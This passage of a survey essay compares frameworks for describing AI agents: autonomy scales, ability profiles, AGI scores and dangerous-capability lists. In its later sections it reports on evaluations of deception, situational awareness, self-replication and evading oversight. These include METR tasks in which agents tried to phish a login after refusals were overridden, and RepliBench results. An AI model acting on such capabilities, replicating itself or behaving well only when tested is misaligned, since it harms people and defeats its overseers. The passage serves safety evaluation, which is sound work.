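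Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment as a possible measure of impact. Empowerment is an agent's capacity to influence, through its own actions, what it will later sense. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents below 0.33 would count as constrained and those at 0.67 or above as comprehensive. This measure would not solve the problem with payments, because an agent that sends money and never sees the account again has hardly changed what it will sense, however large the sum.

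The *Nature* version keeps the four dimensions and the profiles, according to its abstract as reprinted on The Living Library, a website about innovation in governance. The abstract does not describe the matrix, so these objections apply to the one in the 2025 preprint.

### Other candidates, and the difficulty of measuring them

Learning is also missing from the four dimensions, although Shavit and colleagues included adaptability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists learning and adaptation alongside environmental interaction, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence (whether an agent's memory, context and intentions stay consistent). A venue agent that remembers which venues added hidden charges will do better next year, even if its autonomy, tools and goals stay the same.

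Lassiter and Bent also collect existing tests for their dimensions. One measure of navigation, which they place under environmental interaction, scores each successful attempt as ℓ / max(*p*, ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest route and *p* is the length of the agent's route. Failed attempts score zero, and the final result is the average of all attempts. An agent that walks 20 metres to its goal when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.5. The score is precise, but it can't be compared with a score for finding a page on a website. Every list of general properties has this problem, because testers have to measure them in a particular environment, and the result may not apply anywhere else.

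Boddy and Joseph (2025) argue in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* that most benchmarks mix agency with intelligence because they record whether an agent completed its task. Their own dimensions are closer to propensities than to capabilities: preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences across tasks), independent operation, and goal persistence (continuing despite obstacles).

Boddy and Joseph propose measuring these traits separately from skill by training probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to detect each one. Developers could then turn a trait up or down by changing the activity *h* at a chosen layer to *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction associated with the trait and α sets the strength. If this worked, a regulator could limit an agent's persistence without making it less intelligent. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the method still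 needs testing across different agents and uses.

### Autonomy as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and its environment. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's role. Their example is an agent that researches the economic effects of AI, but the levels apply just as well to booking a room.

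| Level | User's role | The venue agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The organiser plans and searches, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the organiser can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks about preferences such as location |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for a missing password, or for approval of the deposit |
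| 5 | Observer | The agent books alone, and the organiser can only read the log or switch it off |

The main evidence for the claim is that the model, the tools and the websites could be identical in every row. Feng's scale also differs from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, despite the similar numbering. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 5 requires an agent that can do every task without oversight. An incompetent venue agent can operate at level 5 on Feng's scale, since the definition doesn't require it to book a suitable room.

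Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, a user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then with more involvement each round, until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability, because an agent designed to stop for approval and one that can't finish without help can both end up at a lower level. The procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which is useful to know but isn't quite the design choice that Feng and colleagues describe.

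### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked in actual use before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

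Working time rose smoothly, even when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that capability was not the only cause, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. That supports Feng and colleagues, although working time is a rough measure, since a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn.

Users' habits also changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and they may also attempt harder tasks.

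A single level may not show which decisions the user makes and which the agent makes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. In both studies, Claude itself classified much of the data, and most of the work was programming, where results are unusually easy to check.

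### Whether risk rises with the control people give up

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the more control people hand over, the greater the risk to people. They rank systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

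"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" considers how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety. It concludes that efficiency could improve or suffer, but that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow. Below the highest level of autonomy, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. At the highest level, the agent writes its own code and may find a route that nobody thought to block. Errors also build up over many steps, and people are more likely to trust an agent's mistakes if it is usually right.

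Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against these risks. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

The argument is persuasive when it compares two versions of the same agent. An organiser who has to approve the deposit has a chance to notice that it is for the wrong room. The argument works less well for comparing different agents, because risk also depends on what an agent can affect. A Go program, for example, is harmless even when nobody supervises it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel agree that full autonomy is undesirable, but make an exception for systems that are fully contained, reliably aligned with people's aims and limited in capability. Feng and colleagues add that involving users can make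 results worse when the material is too complex for them to follow.

Anthropic's replies concern oversight more than full autonomy. Its researchers argue that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people mainly need to be able to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues could accept most of this, since they ask only that people keep some control. Anthropic also had Claude rate nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Claude rated some highly autonomous work as low-risk, such as sending meeting reminders (7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk). This doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues either, because people presumably give agents the most freedom where mistakes do little harm.

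A ban would also need an agreed definition of full autonomy. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues also oppose full autonomy in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), but they mean AI that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. For Feng and colleagues, it means that the user can only watch the agent or switch it off. Claude Code constantly writes and runs new code, which puts it at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale even when a user approves every command. Mitchell and colleagues say elsewhere that the code must go beyond predefined constraints, which would probably exclude Claude Code. A legislator who copied the scale without that condition would ban ordinary programming agents.

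## Lists of mental abilities taken from the study of humans

General properties such as goal complexity are hard to measure, but psychologists have tested people's memory, reasoning and attention for more than a century. Some researchers therefore want to describe AI systems by the same abilities. Their best argument is that these abilities will still matter when tools and benchmarks change. Whatever software venues use in future, the venue agent will have to remember the budget, plan ahead and notice when a price looks wrong. This approach also lets testers compare agents with people by giving both the same tasks. Most readers understand "better than 70% of adults" more easily than a score of 70% on an unfamiliar benchmark.

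Many of these researchers want to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Their lists of abilities overlap a lot, and the researchers differ more in how they score each ability.

### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after five years of work by more than 50 experts. Six of the nine scales cover mental and social abilities: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (with critical thinking) and memory (with learning and knowledge). The other three cover vision, object handling and robotics. Each scale has five levels, and the top level roughly matches human ability.

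Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, including knowing what one doesn't know. The scale for it describes tasks of increasing difficulty.

| Level | What the task demands | The OECD's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The subject is familiar and most details are given | A robot works out whether it can make a soup without lactose, and how long that will take |
| 2 | Some information is missing or ambiguous | An assistant does the weekly shopping on a budget, replaces unavailable products and asks only when in doubt |
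| 3 | Familiar and unfamiliar ideas have to be combined | A robot meets a strange door handle and looks up how it works or experiments |
| 4 | The problem is complex, ambiguous and in an unfamiliar area | An assistant decides whether it has every attachment for some paperwork or must ask somebody |
| 5 | Goals, resources and skills have to be traded off, and the task may need delegating or abandoning | An assistant looks for a file named after an eclipse "or similar", judges what is similar enough, and emails it if it can |

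Unlike the descriptions, the examples don't get steadily harder. Locating and emailing a file (level 5) would probably be easier for most agents than doing a week's shopping well (level 2). Two testers who relied on the examples could easily disagree about an agent's level.

The experts gathered evidence differently for each scale, so the same level on two scales rests on quite different evidence. For language, they sampled half of about 40 types of task that researchers use, such as translation and question answering, and looked at results on the main benchmarks. For vision, they examined 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. For knowledge, learning and memory, they mostly analysed how systems were designed. The OECD placed the best language models at about level 3 for both language and knowledge, and GPT-3.5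 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3 for metacognition.

Two systems at the same level can also have opposite strengths. ChatGPT-4o and Sony's robot dog, AIBO, are both at level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT-4o has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, whereas AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems.

These ratings describe models that are now old. In its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, the OECD team made updating the indicators and linking them to work priorities for 2026. The effort to link them to work led to *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), which compares the abilities that occupations require with those that AI systems have. It covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026). The gap between the two is smallest for routine information processing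 and administrative work, and largest for jobs that need contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility.

### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI system a single percentage score. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities it tests come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which influenced most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people.

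Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total score of 100 would mean AGI. The tests are specifications that anyone can apply by hand, not a fixed set of questions.

| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
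| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, inferring what others think | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
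| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the project's website still listed only these two models, so the definition has not yet helped anyone follow more recent progress.

Under this definition, a model that scored zero for memory storage and full marks everywhere else would total 90 and not count as AGI. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the points is still too generous, because a high score in one domain can offset a zero in another. A geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) would give GPT-5 a total of zero. That seems too harsh for a model that had improved so much since GPT-4, and Hendrycks and colleagues already require full marks for AGI.

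It is less clear that the zero describes agents. *a bad definition of agi*, a blog post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Hendrycks and colleagues disable external tools for the memory tests because they consider such tools workarounds that mask a weakness. But they let GPT-5 write out its reasoning before answering, which arguably uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. The venue agent's scaffold stores a note that one guest uses a wheelchair, and the model reads it the next day. An organiser wants the agent to remember this but has little reason to care whether the memory is inside the model.

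The equal weights are also easy to criticize. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth, but the score depends on how abilities are divided into domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to a table of 16 broad human abilities, minus six physical or sensory ones. That table treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would score 61%. If they had kept ten domains but counted memory storage double, it would score 52%.

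GPT-5 scores 27 to 33 points higher than GPT-4 in all three versions, so the choice of weights matters less for tracking progress than for deciding how close a model is to AGI. Using a structure that predates the argument about AI also has an advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that nobody can narrow the ten domains to suit a particular system without openly revising the definition. It treats the weights and the adaptation of the tests as discretionary choices that need disclosure.

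### Comparing profiles with people

A profile scores each ability separately, so the abilities don't need to be weighted. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists ten faculties and compares a system with people on each one. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties.

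Each faculty divides into narrower abilities, some very relevant to agents. One is prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when a cue arrives. The venue agent needs prospective memory to act on the venue's reply before the noon deadline.

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage test. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that cannot have been in its training data. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. Scoring each faculty separately exposes serious weaknesses that an average could hide, such as when a system beats 99% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning.

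The profiles in the paper are all hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build new tests in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. They also consider earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, weak at comparing AI with people. This is a problem for the whole approach, because such comparison is one of the main reasons to use it.

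They treat tools differently than the AGI definition does. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users only interact with the whole system. They admit that if an agent can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search instead.

The scaffold can greatly affect an agent's score. In September 2026, the ARC Prize organisation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and have to work out the goal. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. If a person's results differed this much between two sittings, a psychologist would suspect the test. Both of Astra's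 results are useful, but a profile of mental abilities can include only one of them as the score for "reasoning".

### Matching abilities to the demands of a task

Existing benchmarks are more useful if researchers know which abilities each question requires. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) labels questions with these abilities and uses the labels to predict whether a model will succeed.

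Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They have not calibrated this by testing people, so the human comparison is only approximate.

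The method has three steps. First, a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiment) reads a guide to each scale and rates every question. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 between them, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs, at 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

Next, they run a model on the questions and fit a curve for each ability. For an ability such as knowledge of natural science, they use only questions on which no other demand is higher. The curve has roughly this form, where *d* is the demand, *a* is the model's ability and *k* sets how steeply success falls:

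P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*)))

A model has a 50% chance of success when a question's demand equals the model's ability. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answers 62% of the selected questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues (2025 preprint) explain that repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Ability is therefore better than accuracy for comparing models across years, provided that the questions are rated soundly.

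The last step is to predict a model's performance by comparing its abilities with the demands of the questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these abilities, so the model should succeed, and it gets 90.5% of GSM8K right. A typical question from OlymMATH Hard, a set of competition problems, has demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, so the model should often fail, and it gets only 13.3% right. If the model's quantitative reasoning fell to 3, it would still do almost as well on GSM8K, but a fall to 1 would lower its score sharply.

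For more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate program for each model, using the 18 demands and a measure of how easily someone could guess the answer. They use a statistic called AUROC, which is 0.5 for random predictions, to report how well the program separates successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong.

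| What the program had to predict | Average AUROC across 15 models |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new ones. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop the method, reports about 88% accuracy for predictions about GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure is probably the AUROC for GPT-4o (0.882), which isn't the percentage of predictions that are correct.

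The labels also showed that the benchmarks had poor construct validity. Each of the 20 failed to cover a good range of difficulty in the abilities it was supposed to test, made substantial demands on other abilities, or both. MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to test medical calculation but mostly tests whether a model can find the right details in a long passage.

The experiments used text questions with clear answers, and none of the models is newer than early 2025. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had few good questions at level 5 and above, where today's best models would need testing. They expect others to extend the scales to agents, but whether an agent succeeds at booking a room over two days could be much harder to predict than whether a model answers an exam question correctly.

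### Whether human abilities fit machines

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and machines may not vary in the same way. Some human abilities may not be very informative about AI. In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues give working memory and processing speed as examples, yet these two make up a fifth of the AGI score. Machines can also do things that people can't. Burnell and colleagues mention sensing distances with lasers and generating images directly. They also added text perception to their list because language models take in text without seeing or hearing it.

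*a bad definition of agi* further argues that the tests assume a mind is a single unit, like a person's. A system might consist of several parts that are stupid separately but intelligent together, and it would fail the tests if testers switched off some of them. Many agents already resemble this. For example, the venue agent couldn't send an email or remember what happened the day before without its scaffold.

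Defenders reasonably reply that a list can use the names of human abilities without adopting the theory of how those abilities are related. Burnell and colleagues measure what a system achieves, whatever mechanism it uses. Zhou and colleagues treat two abilities as distinct if many tasks could need a lot of one and little of the other, even if people or current models tend to be good at both. This defense works better for their scales than for the AGI definition, which takes its domains directly from CHC theory. It also doesn't address abilities that nobody has thought to list because no human has them.

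### What a mental profile leaves out

Suppose the scales rate the venue booking as easy, requiring a little arithmetic and moderate attention. The method would predict success for almost any current model. But an agent without a payment card will fail every time, and its ability profile would not explain why, because none of these lists has an entry for money, accounts or permissions. The closest is the OECD's level 5 example, in which the assistant has to work out whether it can use the email system, but that concerns the agent's knowledge of its access rather than the access itself.

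The researchers mostly accept this. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues consider tests of complete tasks in the intended setting essential before deployment. They see mental profiles as a way to explain failures. If the venue agent books the wrong room, a profile could help show whether it misread the page, forgot the budget or planned badly, and each problem needs a different fix.

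A profile that leaves out access suits someone tracking progress. The events team could use it to estimate how often the agent will make mistakes, but would also need a list of what the agent can access.

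## Lists that start from a feared outcome

The events team mostly worries that the venue agent will make mistakes. A government may worry more about someone deliberately using the same model to cause harm, or about what the model might do if nobody could switch it off. Some researchers therefore start their lists with a harmful outcome, such as a major cyberattack, then work out which abilities an agent would need to cause it and test those abilities.

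Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how to derive such a list. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. The same reasoning applies to smaller harms, such as a fraudster using the venue agent to place bookings with stolen cards. The agent would need to complete forms, write like a genuine customer and try elsewhere when a payment fails. The list can omit skill at choosing good rooms, because the fraud doesn't depend on it.

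The approach is attractive because testers don't spend time on abilities unrelated to danger, and because people can act on the results. A test showing that a model can substantially help someone build a weapon can trigger an if-then commitment, whereas GPT-5's score of 57% on the AGI scale doesn't imply any particular precaution.

### Nine dangerous capabilities

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues applied this approach to harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and listed nine dangerous capabilities.

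| Capability | What it could include |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, then avoiding detection |
| Deception | Telling believable lies and keeping track of what to hide |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't |
| Political strategy | Planning how to gain influence among many competing actors |
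| Weapons acquisition | Gaining access to weapons or helping to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to setbacks |
| AI development | Building new AI systems, including dangerous ones |
| Situational awareness | Telling training, testing and real use apart, and knowing facts about itself |
| Self-proliferation | Escaping its environment, earning money and running many other AI systems |

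Most of these capabilities would help someone attack or influence people. Situational awareness is on the list mainly because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

The list is less selective than the approach is meant to make it. Shevlane and colleagues left out generally useful abilities such as browsing the internet, but long-horizon planning is just as general, and the venue agent needs some of it to book a room. The entries also overlap, since escaping from a secure computer would probably take some skill at cyber-offence. Overlap matters less here than on a list for tracking progress, because nobody needs to add up the scores, and Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities anyway.

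They also wanted tests of propensity, such as whether a model seeks power or resists being shut down. But their rule of thumb treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned (acting on aims its developers did not intend). An assessor can apply this rule before knowing who will use the model or what for. An assessor can't do the same with a list of tools and permissions, because it describes one deployment.

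### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Later in 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested agents for abilities close to self-proliferation. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called these abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself: make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install itself on new computers and improve itself, and change its approach when a strategy fails.

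Kinniment and colleagues focused on autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) because it would make every other risk harder to limit. An assessor would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies of a system could do over several years. Their definition of ARA doesn't require the system to escape from its developer, since someone might leak or steal the model.

They tested abilities relevant to ARA with twelve tasks, which fall roughly into six groups.

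| Part of the problem | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Finding information | Find a password in a set of files; list the ten most-read BBC articles; look up an election result on Wikipedia; identify a company's new employees and their email addresses |
| Using money and services | Set up a Bitcoin wallet; make a phone call through an online service |
| Running AI on computers | Install an open model on a rented server; write a language-model agent; make an agent restart automatically |
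| Improving a model | Train a small model to handle longer texts |
| Getting around a missing ability | Count the dogs in a picture |
| Deceiving a person | Obtain a consenting student's university login through a fake email |

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early version of Claude, and ran each on all twelve tasks. A person judged every attempt complete, partially complete or incomplete. Overseers intercepted actions that could have affected outsiders. When a model refused to do something unethical, they replaced the refusal with agreement, because the study was testing ability rather than willingness.

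The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the fake-email task, one agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name as the target. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that all four agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA).

Those models are long obsolete, but the reasoning behind the tasks still matters. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they believed were easier than ARA, so a system capable of ARA should complete most or all of them. An agent that fails most of the tasks is therefore probably not capable of ARA, but passing all twelve doesn't show that an agent is capable of it. Kinniment and colleagues also warned that a failing result might not hold for the next generation of models, or for the same models after further training.

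The twelve tasks also don't cover the whole definition. Its first element is making money, but no task requires an agent to earn any. Agents often failed to open accounts with online services, so the testers supplied accounts for most tasks to see how the agents handled the other steps. This was a sensible way to learn about each ability, but it meant no attempt tested the full sequence.

### RepliBench and the latest public results

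UK AISI's RepliBench (2025) has 20 evaluations of the skills that self-replication would require. They cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new computers, and keeping it running there.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled with copying a model and keeping it running.

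UK AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and an agent would have to complete several steps in sequence undetected. It also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. UK AISI's posts up to October 2026 include no newer self-replication results, so the public figures probably understate what current models can do.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances in the EU Code

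The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is an official version of this approach. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and a California law.

The Code requires its signatories to assess four risks: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An appendix lists possible sources of risk under three headings.

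| Heading | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Cyber-offence, long-horizon planning, evading oversight, self-replication, using tools |
| Propensities | Departing from what people intended, resisting changes to its goals, colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other sources | Access to tools and infrastructure, the level of human oversight, the number of users |

Affordances are mostly what a particular deployment makes possible, so they include access. Singapore's ARC framework mixes skills with connections, and the separate headings avoid much of that mixing.

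The drawback is a longer and less selective list. For example, "using tools" describes every agent, including harmless ones. The Code also leaves each developer to decide how much of a capability is too much.

### Thresholds at three companies

Many developers had already set such limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that most of the policies it compared set capability thresholds and that eight described conditions for halting development.

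OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories". In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A capability belongs on the list only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI puts less developed concerns, including autonomous replication, into separate research categories.

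The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. Google DeepMind has "critical" levels for severe harm and, since April 2026, lower "tracked" levels that call for proportionately lighter measures.

| Feared outcome | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Tracked Category | Two thresholds: helping people with basic training to make known weapons, and replacing scarce experts in developing new ones | One critical and one tracked level, which also cover radiological and nuclear weapons |
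| Cyberattacks | Tracked Category | None | One critical level |
| Large-scale manipulation | None | None | One critical level, still exploratory |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked Category | One threshold | Two critical levels |
| AI that undermines human control | None | One threshold, for sabotage in high-stakes settings | One tracked level, for stealth and situational awareness |

All three companies cover weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic includes automated research because faster AI progress could make all the other threats develop very quickly. None of the three has a threshold for autonomous replication or for political strategy, which was one of the nine capabilities from 2023. An empty cell means only that no threshold triggers a response, since a company can address a risk in other ways.

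The last row shows how much judgement the derivation involves. Google DeepMind looks for a model that understands its own situation and can hide well enough to get around basic oversight. Anthropic's threshold requires people to rely heavily on the system and give it access to sensitive assets, but the system needs only a "moderate" capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge. OpenAI has no category for this outcome, but a critical blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that a high level of cyber capability triggers safeguards against misalignment. The three companies fear similar outcomes but watch for different warning signs, and there is little public evidence about which sign would appear first.

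### What happens when a company reaches a threshold

Thresholds are useful only if they change what developers do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Google DeepMind may accept more risk from releasing a model if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public.

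Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been tested more seriously than any other so far. The company meets it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, normal progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year and doubled progress is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

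Testing an agent cannot show whether this second condition is met. Somebody has to estimate how fast the whole field or company would have moved without AI, and decide how much of the difference came from AI rather than extra staff or computing power. Google DeepMind's acceleration level has the same difficulty, because a model reaches it only when people have used it to speed up progress substantially. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out an earlier version of its threshold was becoming harder and required "more subjective" assessments than it would like.

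METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

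On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Relying on expectations is reasonable, since a faster trend becomes visible only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

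On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy allows a pause but doesn't list one among the measures planned for this threshold, which include ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical AI development and systematic tests of the models' propensities. Anthropic and METR collected evidence about a specific danger because of the threshold, but the threshold did not determine in advance how the company would respond.

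### Harms that nobody imagined

A list derived from known threats will miss any threat that nobody has thought of. Shevlane and colleagues describe their list as non-exhaustive. They deliberately exclude risks that depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with society, as well as accidents caused by incompetent models. None of their nine capabilities would help the events team predict that the agent will pay for the wrong room. OpenAI's criteria also exclude dangers that it can't yet measure, however severe.

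Developers can revise a list when they learn of new dangers. Shevlane and colleagues recommend monitoring models after release and designing new tests around any unexpected behaviour. This works for harms that start small and give people time to react, but it helps little if the first case is a catastrophe.

A better reply is that very different harms require many of the same abilities. An agent that plans well, deceives people and breaks into computers would be useful in schemes that nobody has yet imagined, so testing those abilities offers some protection against such schemes. However, as the entries become more general, the list looks more like a profile of mental abilities and loses part of its original advantage, because it is harder to claim that it measures only what is dangerous.

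Developers can state how much they rely on having anticipated the relevant threats. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of the eight claims in its assessment of misaligned models. Reviewers can challenge that claim directly, even though nobody can prove that a list of threats is complete.

### Parts and the whole

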